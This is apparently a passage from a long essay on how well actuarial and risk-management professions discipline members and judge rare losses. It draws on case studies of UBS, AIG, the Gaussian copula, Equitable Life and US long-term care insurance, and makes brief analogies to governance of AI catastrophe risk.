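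The other case, from August 2026, concerned a valuation of retirees' medical and life insurance benefits. Despite doubting his own qualifications, the actuary copied a deficient two-page template from a retired employee who was not an actuary (American Academy of Actuaries, 2026). He assumed that 50% of spouses would take part in the plan, although the data in his own report showed 61%. He also treated four months of prescription drug claims as a full year's cost. The Academy suspended him for a year.

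In both cases, another actuary could establish the faults from the file. The 50% figure in the second case was a judgment, but the panel could compare it with an observed 61%.

The best-known expert on catastrophes in the Academy's list is James Stanard, the founder of RenaissanceRe, a company that insures other insurers against disasters. The American Academy of Actuaries (2010) reprimanded him after a court found that he had committed securities fraud, a matter unrelated to his judgment of hurricanes and earthquakes. He had helped arrange a sham reinsurance deal that let the company defer $26.2 million of its 2001 earnings to later years, according to Insurance Day's *Ex-RenRe boss Stanard is fined $100,000 in finite reinsurance case*.

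### Why misjudging a rare event is hard to punish

The panel did not find in any of these cases that an actuary had given a rare event the wrong probability. The ABCD's *Annual Summary of Activities 2024* (2025) includes two allegations that come closer. One is that an actuary's careless reserving caused an insurer's insolvency, and the other is that an actuary declared reserves sufficient without properly considering "moderately adverse conditions". The ABCD doesn't reveal the outcome of individual allegations, so either may not have been upheld.

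Even the second allegation is not really about tail risk, because the relevant standard of practice defines moderately adverse conditions as unfavourable, but not extreme, events that have a reasonable probability of occurring. An actuary can meet that standard without considering a 1-in-200-year loss.

Suppose an actuary estimates the 1-in-200-year loss at $1.2 billion, the insurer then loses $3 billion, and someone complains. Hugh Miller's simulation showed that such an estimate can be far off even if the actuary makes no mistake, so a panel could not infer from the loss that the actuary was at fault. It would have to show that the actuary ignored data, skipped a step or failed to explain an assumption, and any penalty would then be for a breach of procedure.

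An actuary who discovers that an American reserve opinion relied on incorrect data may have to correct it, but under the NAIC's instructions, an opinion is not in error merely because actual results differ from those projected. This is fair to actuaries, and few would sign an opinion if they could be disciplined for bad luck. But it also means an actuary whose estimates were consistently too optimistic could avoid discipline for a long time.

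Panels judge an actuary's work by what other actuaries would have done, so if the whole profession overlooks a risk, no actuary falls short of the standard by missing it. This is a serious weakness for rare events, because people who learn from the same textbooks and use similar data tend to miss the same things. The IFoA's Regulatory Board recognises the general problem and lists "insufficient challenge of established practices and theory" in its register of emerging risks to the public. But an actuary who accepts established practice is very unlikely to face a complaint for doing so.

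Disciplining actuaries for poor documentation is useful, even if it may be a substitute for disciplining them for poor judgment. If actuaries have to write down their assumptions and reasons, others can challenge them before a loss happens, and nobody can rewrite the forecast afterwards. For AI risk, a developer's staff could likewise record how likely they thought a catastrophe was and why, and a panel could check whether they had left out evidence they knew about. But the panel would have nothing like the observed 61% to check the probability against.

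### Good conduct or weak enforcement?

Discipline may be rare because actuaries behave well. They spend years qualifying and have a lot to lose. Many also ask for advice before a problem becomes a breach, which they would have little reason to do if they were indifferent to the code. Requests for guidance rose from eight in 1992 to 114 in 2025, and recent ones include what to do when management presses an actuary to sign defective filings or alters assumptions that were carefully developed.

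But the figures fit weak enforcement just as well. If, for example, 1% of the Academy's members committed a material breach each year, there would be about 210 breaches. The ABCD received 19 new inquiries in 2025, so even if all of them were justified and concerned Academy members, they would have covered only about 9% of those breaches.

The duty to report doesn't settle the question either. In 2025, 31 of the 114 requests for guidance involved Precept 13, and some were about how to complain when the facts were confidential. Yet no inquiry in 2024 or 2025 included an allegation that an actuary had failed to report a colleague. The likelier explanation seems to be that such failures rarely come to light, because the person who knows about one is usually the actuary who didn't report. It is also possible that everyone who should have reported did so.

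The sanctions may also be too mild to deter much. Since 1992 the ABCD has privately counselled 90 actuaries, more than it has recommended for discipline. The ABCD acknowledges that some of them regard counselling as little more than an annoyance or a slap on the wrist.

To distinguish the two explanations, the profession could inspect a random sample of reserve opinions each year, regardless of complaints. The IFoA reviews how its members work in particular areas, such as divorce reports and cyber risk, but these reviews mainly describe practice and encourage improvements. They don't measure how often actuaries break the rules.

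For rare events, weak enforcement is the better explanation. A system that depends on complaints works only if someone notices the harm. Divorce reports draw complaints because the people they affect read them and can spot mistakes. If an actuary underestimates a 1-in-200-year loss, the next decade will probably pass without one, and the insurer's customers and shareholders will have nothing to complain about until one occurs. The low number of disciplinary cases therefore provides almost no evidence about how well actuaries judge tail risk.

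### Reserved roles

A conduct code has more force when the law reserves some work for members of a professional body. In Illinois, for example, some public pension work requires membership of the Academy or the Society of Actuaries, according to Wirepoints, an advocacy site that campaigns on the state's finances. In 2018 the Academy suspended an actuary who worked for many Illinois pension funds. He did not belong to the Society, so he stood to lose that work as well as his title.

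Reserved roles also give actuaries a way around the confidentiality rules. Precept 9 allows them to reveal confidential information when the law requires it, so legislators can decide when a regulator should hear about a problem. The main roles differ in how far they go:

| | US appointed actuary (property and casualty) | UK chief actuary of an insurer | UK scheme actuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The insurer's board, which notifies the state regulator | The insurer, with the approval of the Prudential Regulation Authority | The pension scheme's trustees |
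| Main output | A signed opinion on reserves, filed with the regulator | Reports to the board on the reliability of the reserves, and opinions on underwriting and reinsurance | Valuations and certificates of the scheme's funding |
| Duty to go to the regulator | Narrow: mainly if an opinion relied on wrong data and the insurer fails to pass on the correction | Broad: anything of which the regulator would reasonably expect notice | Breaches of pension law likely to be materially significant to the regulator |

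In all three cases, whoever appoints the actuary can also remove them, which gives the actuary a reason to avoid conflict. The American rules on disclosing disagreements when an actuary is replaced reduce this pressure. In Britain, the insurer must notify the Prudential Regulation Authority when its chief actuary leaves, and the authority can withdraw its approval of someone it no longer considers fit for the role.

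The British duty for chief actuaries is better suited to rare losses than the American one. An American appointed actuary has to correct facts that were wrong at the time of the opinion. A British chief actuary has to report what the regulator would expect to hear, which probably includes a belief that the insurer could not survive a plausible disaster, even if every figure in the accounts is correct. But the actuary still has to decide that the worry is serious enough to report, which takes judgment and courage that are hard to certify through exams and codes.

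The list of reserved roles can also shrink. In April 2024, the IFoA stopped requiring a practising certificate for the actuary who reviews a life insurer's figures for its auditor.

No comparable role requires the FRM. American rules require large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer with experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms, but they do not require any particular credential. A risk manager who loses the FRM title for breaking GARP's code can therefore stay in the same job if the bank agrees.

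## How did certified risk professionals perform before and during the 2008 crisis?

Nobody knows whether holders of the FRM did better or worse than other risk managers in the crisis, so the crisis is not evidence for or against the credential. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many holders each bank employed in 2007, what jobs they had and how much each bank then lost. There seems to be no public record of this. Ginnis gives the number of holders in 2023 but not in 2007, and does not say which banks employed them.

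The better evidence on how certified risk professionals performed comes from the methods that risk professionals used, and from a few firms whose losses regulators and researchers have examined in detail. The rise in FRM registrations during the crisis doesn't show how well they performed, although GARP's chief executive attributes it partly to a syllabus that covered derivatives and added lessons from the crisis as it unfolded.

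Most of these losses began with American mortgages. Banks pooled mortgages and sold bonds that paid investors out of the borrowers' repayments. They then pooled many of these bonds into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) and divided it into slices called tranches. The equity tranche bears the first losses, the mezzanine tranche the next, and the senior tranche only what remains. The senior tranche is typically about 80% of the whole, so a fifth of the pool must default before its investors lose anything (Donnelly and Embrechts, *The Devil Is in the Tails*, 2010). Rating agencies gave senior tranches their top rating, AAA, and bankers called the safest layer "super senior".

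### Value at risk at UBS

A VaR estimate depends heavily on the period its data cover. A bank that estimates its one-day VaR at the 99% level from the last 500 trading days is in effect relying on the five worst days in two years. If those years were calm, the estimate will be too low and will stay so until enough bad days have entered the data.

UBS fit this pattern in 2007, when its daily losses exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) estimate 29 times. Sixteen of these breaches came in the third quarter and were the bank's first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. A correct VaR at the 99% level would be exceeded less than once a quarter on average. Credit Suisse had seven breaches in the same quarter, and Bear Stearns had ten at the 95% level, where about three would be normal.

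But more data would not have saved UBS, because its most damaging positions hardly entered its VaR calculation. The bank's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, described how this happened in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). UBS put together CDOs, sold the riskier tranches and kept super senior ones. It also bought super senior tranches from other banks, and held about $50 billion of them in total when the crisis began. Because they were rated AAA, UBS treated them as adding nothing to VaR, so they did not appear in key internal risk reports. UBS eventually wrote down about $21.7 billion on these tranches, half of its total write-downs of $42.8 billion.

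Senior managers also saw only positions net of hedges. UBS counted some positions as fully hedged even though their hedges covered just the first 2–4% of losses. Such a hedge on a $1 billion position would pay at most $40 million, yet the reports showed no position at all. A simple limit on the face value of the CDOs would have reduced the danger without requiring anyone to estimate a probability, but most of the business lines had no such limit.

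Top executives relied mainly on stress tests, which failed as well. UBS based its stress tests on historical statistics and had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. This was poor judgment more than poor calculation, since someone had evidently considered the harsher assumptions. UBS later acknowledged in its annual filings that neither its risk measures nor its qualitative assessments had fully captured "the deep tail risk in the portfolio".

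### The Gaussian copula

The value of a CDO tranche depends on how likely the bonds in the pool are to default together. The usual tool for estimating this was the Gaussian copula. David Li proposed using copulas for this purpose in a 2000 paper, and by the end of 2004 the three main rating agencies had adopted the Gaussian version. It was attractive because it could use a single correlation, assumed to be the same for every pair of borrowers.

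Donnelly and Embrechts use an imaginary CDO of 125 bonds to show how much depends on correlation. Each bond has the same chance of defaulting within a year, and investors recover nothing from a bond that defaults. The equity tranche bears the first three defaults, the mezzanine tranche the next three and the senior tranche the three after that. The table assumes a 2% chance of default. To make defaults correlated, it uses a beta distribution to vary the chance from year to year around an average of 2%, so that some years are bad for all the bonds at once.

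| Correlation between defaults | Expected loss, equity (bonds) | Expected loss, mezzanine (bonds) | Expected loss, senior (bonds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.09 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 1.79 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

In every row, an average of 2.5 bonds default per year. But the expected loss on the senior tranche is about 17 times as high with a correlation of 5% as with none. The senior tranche loses money only if at least seven bonds default. This has a 1.3% chance of happening if defaults are independent, and a 12% chance if their correlation is 5%. The equity tranche does better as correlation rises, because years with no defaults also become more common. (At very high correlations the senior tranche's expected loss falls again. If the bonds always defaulted together or not at all, it would be 0.06.)

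An analyst could choose the right correlation and still go wrong, because the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. Tail dependence measures how likely one loss is to be extreme when another is. Formally, it is the limit of

P(Y is above its q-quantile, given that X is above its q-quantile)

as q approaches 1, where a loss above its q-quantile is among the worst 1 − q of outcomes.

Two normally distributed losses with a correlation of 0.7 show why the limit is zero. If the first is 3 standard deviations above its average, the second is expected to be 2.1 above its own, with a remaining standard deviation of about 0.71. The chance that it exceeds that expectation by the 0.9 needed to reach 3 as well is about 10%. If the first loss is 5 standard deviations above average, the gap is 1.5 and the chance is 1.8%. At 10 standard deviations, the gap is 3 and the chance is about 1 in 75,000. The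 chance shrinks towards zero because the gap keeps growing while the spread stays the same.

The model therefore treats the most extreme defaults as nearly independent, although in real crises companies default in clusters. Other copulas, such as the Gumbel copula, avoid this. Donnelly and Embrechts simulated 5,000 pairs of values with the Gaussian copula and 5,000 with the Gumbel. Both sets had the same normal distributions and a correlation of about 0.7. Both values exceeded 3 standard deviations in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs. The Gumbel copula's tail dependence here is 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

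Critics had described these flaws in print years before the crisis. Sibuya proved in 1960 that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. Embrechts raised the problem in a talk in New York in March 1999, where Li told him that he wanted to apply copulas to CDOs. Other researchers published alternatives in 2001 and 2003. In May 2005, rating agencies unexpectedly downgraded Ford and General Motors. Investors who had used the model to hedge CDO tranches lost so much that the Wall Street Journal explained the model's limitations on its front page.

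Embrechts was one of the critics, so he has an interest in showing that people ignored them. But the dates are on record, and examiners could have tested candidates on this weakness well before 2007. Knowing about the weakness was evidently not enough to change industry practice, since the model remained an industry standard even after the crisis.

### AIG

American International Group (AIG) earned more than 90% of its revenue from insurance. But AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary with about 400 of the group's roughly 100,000 employees, contributed most to AIG's near-bankruptcy in September 2008.

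The subsidiary sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a particular bond or loan defaults. By the end of 2007, AIG had sold swaps with a face value of $527 billion, mostly on super senior tranches. Swaps worth $379 billion of this total mainly helped European banks reduce the capital their regulators required, and another $70 billion covered corporate debt. The remaining $78 billion covered "multi-sector" CDOs, which contained several kinds of loans, including subprime mortgages.

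AIG's models indicated that defaults would never reach the super senior tranches. In August 2007 the subsidiary's head said it was hard to see any reasonable scenario in which it would lose even one dollar on the swaps. He may have been nearly right about defaults, since AIG's main regulator reported in March 2009 that there were still no credit losses on the swaps on super senior tranches of CDOs. *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (Peirce, 2014) reports that the subsidiary did not hedge these swaps and planned to keep them until the CDOs matured.

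But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral if the market value of a CDO fell or AIG's own credit rating dropped. If a $100 million tranche lost 30% of its market value, AIG might have to provide about $30 million, even if investors in the tranche were still receiving every payment.

| Type of swap | Face value, end of 2007 | Collateral, Dec 2007 | Collateral, June 2008 | Collateral, Sept 2008 |
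|---|---|---|---|---|
| For banks' regulatory capital | $379 billion | none | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| On corporate debt | $70 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| On multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion | $2.7 billion | $13.2 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Total | $527 billion | $2.9 billion | $13.8 billion | $32.8 billion |

The swaps on multi-sector CDOs made up 15% of the face value but 96% of the collateral by September 2008. AIG's executives had not prepared for this because, Peirce writes, they did not know the collateral depended on the CDOs' market value. The company did not model the risk of running out of cash on these contracts until 2007.

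Simple arithmetic was enough to see the problem. If the CDOs lost a quarter of their market value and AIG had to cover the whole decline, it would need $19.5 billion, but it had $17.6 billion in cash and similar assets on July 1, 2008. Someone could have asked what AIG would do in that case without knowing how likely it was.

By 2005 AIG had noticed that mortgage lenders' standards were falling, and it decided to stop insuring new CDOs that contained subprime mortgages. But it kept the swaps it had already sold.

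AIG also lost cash through its life insurers, which lent securities to banks and brokers for cash collateral. Most securities lenders invest this cash in safe short-term assets, but AIG invested most of it in longer-term AAA mortgage securities, which then fell in value and became hard to sell. When the borrowers learned of AIG's difficulties, they asked for about $24 billion back between September 12 and 30. On September 16 the Federal Reserve announced a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion.

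In Stulz's terms, AIG's main failure was leaving out a risk. It focused on the chance of default and neglected the demands for cash that could ruin it even if no default occurred.

### Businesses that had actuaries

No actuary seems to have been required to sign off on AIG's swaps. American appointed actuaries give opinions on insurers' reserves, but AIG Financial Products was not an insurer. State insurance regulators had no authority over it, as the consultant Joy Schwartzman pointed out soon after the rescue in an interview published by Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm.

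Schwartzman also said that AIG's insurance companies were still well capitalised, which was too optimistic. According to Peirce, the securities lending had left some of the life insurers with dangerously little capital. State regulators oversaw these companies, and were among more than 400 regulators overseeing parts of AIG around the world. The companies also needed an actuary's opinion on their reserves, but reserving a role for actuaries does little good if the danger lies outside the question they have to answer.

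Bond insurers are a fairer test of whether actuaries would have helped. They guarantee the payments on bonds, so their guarantees work much like AIG's swaps. Unlike AIG Financial Products, they were regulated insurers, and Schwartzman noted that actuaries already analysed their reserves, exposures and capital. Some bond insurers still guaranteed mortgage CDOs, according to *The Financial Crisis and Lessons for Insurers* (Klein, Ma and colleagues, 2009), a review sponsored by actuarial bodies.

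At the end of 2008, UBS held protection from bond insurers with a face value of $21.5 billion, 89% of it from insurers rated BBB or lower. UBS calculated that the protection would be worth $12.3 billion if the insurers were certain to pay, then deducted $7.0 billion because they might not. Its risk managers had overlooked that a bond insurer is most likely to fail when the CDOs it guarantees lose value, which is when its customers need the money.

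Schwartzman did not describe what the bond insurers' actuaries recommended, so they may have given good advice that managers ignored. But their presence did not keep these companies out of the market for mortgage CDOs.

### Ignorance or lack of power

Risk managers may have failed because they didn't see the danger or because nobody listened to them. A certification exam can help risk managers recognize danger, but it can't make a board listen to them.

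Looking back on the crisis, Donnelly and Embrechts conclude both that "we were not listened to" and that "we did not know". They write that firms pushed out risk managers who questioned the belief that house prices could only go up, but they don't name any of the managers or firms.

The official inquiry into UBS points mainly to ignorance. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that the people responsible for risk control had recognised the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses. UBS added to its super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007, and the managers responsible considered asking for higher limits. They would hardly have done so if they had expected to lose billions. The bank was also able to refuse risk, and repeatedly turned down requests to take more of it in areas it regarded as dangerous, such as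 lending to heavily indebted companies.

Other findings suggest that warnings had too little influence:

- Traders put pressure on risk control staff to decide quickly, and the staff tended to do their checks as fast and sparingly as possible.
- Executives had been discussing limits on the growth of the balance sheet since 2005, but a senior risk committee rejected firm limits in March 2007, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year.
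- Internal auditors told the same committee that an AAA-rated CDO tranche can lose its protection suddenly in a falling market. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of the investment bank's positions, but the results came after the crisis had begun.
- The bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages in 2007 while its trading teams were asking for higher risk limits, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

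*UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* reports that the bank said it had put too much emphasis on growth and not enough on controlling risks. But even the analysts who warned about subprime mortgages did not expect AAA-rated securities to lose value. With more power, they might have persuaded the bank to buy fewer risky mortgages, but probably not to sell its super senior CDOs.

Ignorance therefore seems the better explanation at UBS, although pressure from traders helped preserve it by discouraging careful checks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the commission relied partly on the bank's own investigation, and employees had good reason to say they hadn't known. The commission also had an interest in finding that the danger was hard to see, because supervisors had missed it too. The balance may have been different at other banks. But certifying that employees were willing to speak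 up would have helped little if they thought they owned some of the safest assets in the market.

### Would more actuaries have made a difference?

The actuary W. James MacGinnitie thought so. In *Actuaries Would Have Made a Difference*, an essay that the Society of Actuaries published in 2008, he argues that the crisis would have been less painful if more actuaries had been involved. He gives ten reasons, and some are much better than others:

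1. Actuaries know that most risks have fatter tails than the normal distribution. This is a fair criticism of much financial modelling, but Donnelly and Embrechts describe the Gaussian copula itself as an actuarial formula that the industry used far beyond its original purpose. Actuarial ideas contributed to the problem as well as to the criticism of it.
2. Actuaries use long records and keep extreme events in the data. That would have improved many VaR estimates. But there was no long record for the new mortgages. David Ingram, of the reinsurance broker Willis Re, told a meeting of casualty actuaries in November 2008 that lenders had tried this kind of mortgage securitisation once and it had failed the first time, Insurance Journal reported.
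3. Actuaries ask whether underwriting standards have changed. This is one of his strongest points, because the mortgages issued from about 2006 performed much worse than the models predicted. Still, AIG noticed the change and kept its old swaps, while mortgage insurers, whose whole business was this risk, expanded into riskier loans.
4. Actuaries understand spirals, in which companies keep repackaging the same risk and passing it on. They learned about them the hard way. MacGinnitie's own example is a costly spiral in workers' compensation insurance, and reinsurers had also suffered one in the London market.
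5. Actuaries can value obligations that have no active market. This could have produced more sensible prices for mortgage securities during the panic. It would not have rescued AIG, which had to provide collateral according to market values even if those were too low.
6. Actuaries take a long-term view. So did AIG's swap business, which intended to hold its contracts to maturity. It ran out of cash first.
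7. Actuaries compare their models with results and correct them. This works for mortgage defaults, which happen every month. It works badly for a loss that happens once in a generation, because the correction comes too late.
8. Actuaries have to explain their work in enough detail for another actuary to appraise it. UBS's senior managers never received a concise overview of the bank's subprime positions, so a similar requirement might have helped a great deal.
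9. Actuaries have professional standards and a disciplinary code, though the disciplinary record offers almost no evidence that these work for rare losses.
10. Actuaries feel responsible for keeping promises to policyholders and pensioners. This could restrain someone who sees a danger. The inquiry into UBS found people who believed that the bank was safe, and a stronger sense of duty would not by itself have corrected them.

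The history of spirals also suggests that contracts may matter more than understanding. Michael Fackler, in *The Global Financial Crisis* (2023), compares the chain of CDOs with chains of reinsurance, in which reinsurers pass part of their risk to other reinsurers. If the last company in a reinsurance chain fails, the one before it still has to pay its own customer, so each company has a reason to choose a strong partner. In a CDO chain, the buyer pays in advance, so the seller doesn't need to care whether the buyer is sound or understands the product, and hiring actuaries would not have changed that incentive.

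Insurers suffered less than banks from subprime mortgages. Analysts quoted by the Milliman consultant Ram Kelkar estimated that insurers held 10% of outstanding residential mortgage debt but bore only 5% of the losses. Kelkar attributes the difference mainly to tighter regulation and capital requirements, and Klein and colleagues likewise point to strict rules on derivatives and on keeping lines of insurance separate, though actuaries may deserve some of the credit. Insurers also lost money on guarantees they had attached to variable annuities (retirement products whose value depends on financial markets), and calculating the cost of such guarantees is actuarial work.

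Klein and colleagues blame the crisis primarily on the belief, shared by policymakers, economists and investors, that house prices could not fall much across the whole United States. Actuaries relied on much the same economists and data, so additional actuaries would probably have shared this belief rather than corrected it.

MacGinnitie's best argument is therefore for the profession's rules, not for actuaries' better foresight. Don Mango, of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, made this case at the meeting of casualty actuaries, where he asked whether any licensed professional had given an opinion on the value of the mortgage securities and proposed copying the profession's licences, standards and disciplinary process in the credit markets. A signed and detailed opinion would at least have made someone state the assumption about house prices where others could challenge it. But the bond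 insurers already had actuaries and regulators, so the opinion would have had to cover a possible national fall in house prices, not only whether reserves were adequate under accepted assumptions.

The profession's defenders also argue that enterprise risk management did not fail, because firms had never properly implemented it. The introduction to the Society of Actuaries' *Risk Management* (2008), the collection that includes MacGinnitie's essay, attributes this view to several authors. The claim is hard to test, since one can say of any collapsed firm that it had not really implemented risk management. UBS had VaR limits, stress tests, internal auditors and formal approval procedures, and its managers trusted them too much.

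Aaron Brown, a risk manager who worked at banks and hedge funds, writes that every firm that took modern risk management very seriously and did it well survived, while some of the others failed. The claim appears in O'Reilly's *Why Risk Managers Failed to Prevent the Financial Crisis*, an extract from his book *Red-Blooded Risk*. The extract doesn't list the firms, and it is easy to decide after a crisis that the survivors were the ones that had taken risk seriously.

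Brown also observes that among firms that did not do a great job of risk management, those that hardly tried generally did no worse than those that made an average effort. He explains that a firm with no respect for anyone with a risk management title could still have strong financial controls and traders who managed risk well. If he is right, improving a firm's risk management from poor to average gives it little protection. A certificate that set only a minimum standard could then reassure a board without making its company any safer.

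## How have actuaries handled risks that their records did not contain?

Banks and their risk managers made most of the decisions that failed in 2008, but actuaries set the terms of the pension guarantees and long-term care policies described below, and the losses on both were large. They handled hurricane risk poorly until 1992 and much better afterwards. With climate change, they have begun to judge losses that nobody has experienced.

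### A guarantee that looked worthless

Equitable Life was the world's oldest mutual life insurer, owned by its policyholders. From 1957 it sold pension policies that guaranteed the rate at which a customer's savings would later turn into an annuity, a yearly income for life. More than 40 firms sold such guarantees in Britain, according to Ballotta and Haberman.

The most popular guarantee promised men aged 65 an income of £111 a year for every £1,000 saved (Boyle and Hardy, 2003, *Guaranteed Annuity Options*). It seemed to cost insurers nothing because long-term interest rates averaged about 11% in the 1970s and 1980s, so savings bought a bigger income on the open market. The insurers apparently assumed that rates would never again fall to the 5–6% at which the guarantee would start to cost them money, although rates had been about that low for part of the 1960s.

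The records were less helpful on how long pensioners would live. Many insurers still used a mortality table designed for people who bought annuities in 1955, with no allowance for later improvements in life expectancy.

Suppose a man retires with £100,000. The guarantee gives him one pound of income for every nine pounds saved, or £11,111 a year. If the market price of £1 a year for life is a, the insurer's extra cost is

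£100,000 × (a / 9 − 1)

or nothing if a is below £9. With interest at 5% and the latest mortality table in Boyle and Hardy's comparison, a is about £11.66. His income then costs £129,520 to provide, and the insurer has to find the missing £29,520.

| Mortality table | Remaining life expectancy of a man of 65 | Guarantee costs money if interest falls below | Cost on £100,000 at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
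| Annuity buyers in 1955 | 14.3 years | 5.6% | £4,450 |
| Experience of 1979–82, projected to 2010 | 16.9 years | 7.0% | £16,530 |
| Experience of 1991–94, projected to 2020 | 19.8 years | 8.2% | £29,520 |

Interest rates had to halve from their average of 11% before the guarantee cost anything on the oldest table, but they had to fall by only a quarter on the newest.

The cost is also proportional to the savings, which grew very fast. Good investment results normally make an insurer safer, but they made this promise more expensive. A policy invested in British shares that earned 15% a year after charges would have turned £100 into £1,637 over 20 years, and the guaranteed rate applied to the full £1,637.

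### How Equitable responded

In October 1975, when government bonds yielded around 16%, Equitable increased its guaranteed annuity rates to compete for business. It sold policies on those terms until 1988, and most existing customers could keep contributing at the same rates afterward. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case* shows that Equitable's actuaries knew how to limit such guarantees or charge for them. In group pension policies, Equitable could revise the rates for future contributions every five years, and it charged university teachers separately for a guarantee. A study group of the Insurance Institute of London had also warned in 1959 that this type of business could lose money if people lived longer.

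Market annuity rates fell below the guaranteed ones in late 1993. Equitable responded by paying a smaller final bonus to anyone who used the guarantee. Chris Headdon, the appointed actuary, explained the method to directors in 1998 using the example of a customer whose £100,000 consisted of £80,000 in guaranteed benefits and a £20,000 bonus. If the guaranteed rate was 10% and the market rate 9%, Equitable would cut the bonus to £10,000. The customer would get 10% of £90,000, or £9,000 a year, which is what the full £100,000 would have bought at the market rate.

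A junior actuary, Andrew Soundy, had warned in November 1993 that customers might think this underhand. Two actuaries senior to him, including Headdon, overruled him. Headdon later put the worst-case cost of applying the guarantee to customers' full savings at £1.5 billion, but he expected to reserve only about £100 million because he was relying on the bonus policy to survive.

Equitable brought a test case against a policyholder, Alan Hyman. It won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal, and the House of Lords ruled against it in July 2000. The Lords held that the directors could not use their discretion over bonuses to take away what the contracts promised, or make the holders of guarantees bear the cost among themselves. The other policyholders therefore had to contribute to the cost.

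Equitable had planned for six possible outcomes, including the one that occurred. Yet the month before the ruling, one of its managers thought it inconceivable that the court would require the same level of bonus for everyone. In January 1999, Equitable's solicitor had suggested a separate fund for new money, which would have protected new customers if Equitable lost the case, but Equitable did not pursue the idea.

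The risk that finally broke Equitable was therefore legal. No mortality table or interest rate model could have estimated it, and the company seems to have sought no legal advice on the bonus policy until 1998, almost five years after adopting it. The inquiry concluded that actuaries were not competent to settle the legal question, and criticised the management for not confronting it sooner. To judge the risk well, an actuary would have needed to recognise that the largest uncertainty lay outside actuarial work and that a lawyer should review it.

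### One man in two jobs

A British life insurer's appointed actuary was supposed to warn the board, and if necessary the regulator, about threats to its solvency. Roy Ranson held this post at Equitable from 1982 and was also its chief executive from 1991 to 1997, which made him responsible for checking his own decisions.

Lord Penrose, a judge, investigated Equitable Life for the government. In *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004), he thought that claims of £1.5 billion should not have brought down a company with funds of £32 billion. The deeper cause, in his view, was that Equitable had for years paid bonuses it could not afford, as a minister summarised to Parliament (Hansard, 2004). By the end of 2000, £1.8 billion had left the fund because maturing policies took more than their fair share. Most of the £32 billion already belonged to policyholders, and Equitable had given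 away the spare capital that would have absorbed an unexpected loss.

Penrose found that Ranson did not tell the board about the bonus policy's risks, and that the non-executive directors depended on him so heavily that they could not influence actuarial matters. He also described a reinsurance contract that Equitable counted as security. Headdon wrote in a side letter that the contract would be cancelled if claims exceeded £100 million, and the regulator did not know about the letter.

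The regulators relied on the appointed actuary as a whistle-blower and did not question what Equitable's annual returns implied about its solvency and bonuses, according to the Health Service Ombudsman, who also investigated complaints against government departments. Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact* reports her conclusion that the regulators should never have accepted Ranson in both posts. The profession's inquiry, the Faculty and Institute of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, recommended that actuaries resist holding both posts at once.

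In *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*, Headdon disputes Penrose's account and blames the House of Lords ruling for the crisis. Collins, Dewing and Russell argue in *Between Maxwell and Micawber* that the Penrose report is a constructed story, with characters and a plot, as well as a statement of facts. Their argument is a reasonable caution about how much to blame Ranson personally. But whatever his share of the blame, the arrangement was flawed because it gave the board no independent view of the actuary's work, even though a fully qualified actuary held the reserved role.

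The government then asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the whole profession. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) found that professional standards were weak, ambiguous or too limited, and that nobody actively monitored whether actuaries followed them. It also found that many clients trusted their actuary's advice without examining it. Morris considered a dedicated state regulator too expensive for a profession with only 4,500 qualified practising members, and recommended independent oversight by the Financial Reporting Council instead.

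Reform was quick. The appointed actuary role in life insurance ended in December 2004, and auditors of life insurers now had to take advice from a second actuary. The Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations made to it* (2006) records that the Financial Reporting Council set up a board to write technical standards, and that the council's oversight body took responsibility for the profession in April 2006. These changes deal well with concealment and conflicts of interest. They would have done less to prevent the original mistake of the 1970s, because a second actuary using the same mortality table would probably have approved the guarantee.

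### Long-term care insurance

American insurers made a similar mistake with long-term care insurance, though concealment played a much smaller part. This insurance pays for a nursing home or help at home when the policyholder can no longer manage alone. Customers typically buy it in their fifties or sixties and claim decades later, so actuaries in the 1980s had to price it with almost no evidence of what future claims would be. A specialist interviewed in The Actuary (1997) pointed out that life insurance had 200 years of tables and health insurance had about 50, but the first study to combine several companies' experience of long-term care appeared in January 1995 and covered five years.

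Insurers also had to assume how many customers would lapse, or stop paying and give up their cover. The premium is meant to stay level while the risk rises with age, so customers overpay at first and the insurer invests the surplus. Anyone who lapses leaves that money behind, and insurers counted on it to charge everyone less. They took their lapse rates from health insurance, according to Broker World's *Reflecting On Rates*, and even in 2000 they assumed an average lapse rate of 2.8% a year for new policies after the first few years.

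But customers held on to their policies. The effect of a small error is easy to work out if one ignores deaths:

| Yearly lapse rate | Share of customers left after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.8% | 57% |
| 1% | 82% |

An insurer that expected 5% and got 1% would have more than twice as many customers left at the ages when they start to claim. These customers would also have paid more premiums, which offsets some of the cost, but level premiums are too low to cover claims at those ages.

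Falling interest rates and longer lives made this worse. Insurers had set their prices when rates were high, and a dollar invested for 20 years grows to $4.66 at 8% but $2.65 at 5%. Policyholders who lived longer than expected also had more years in which to need care.

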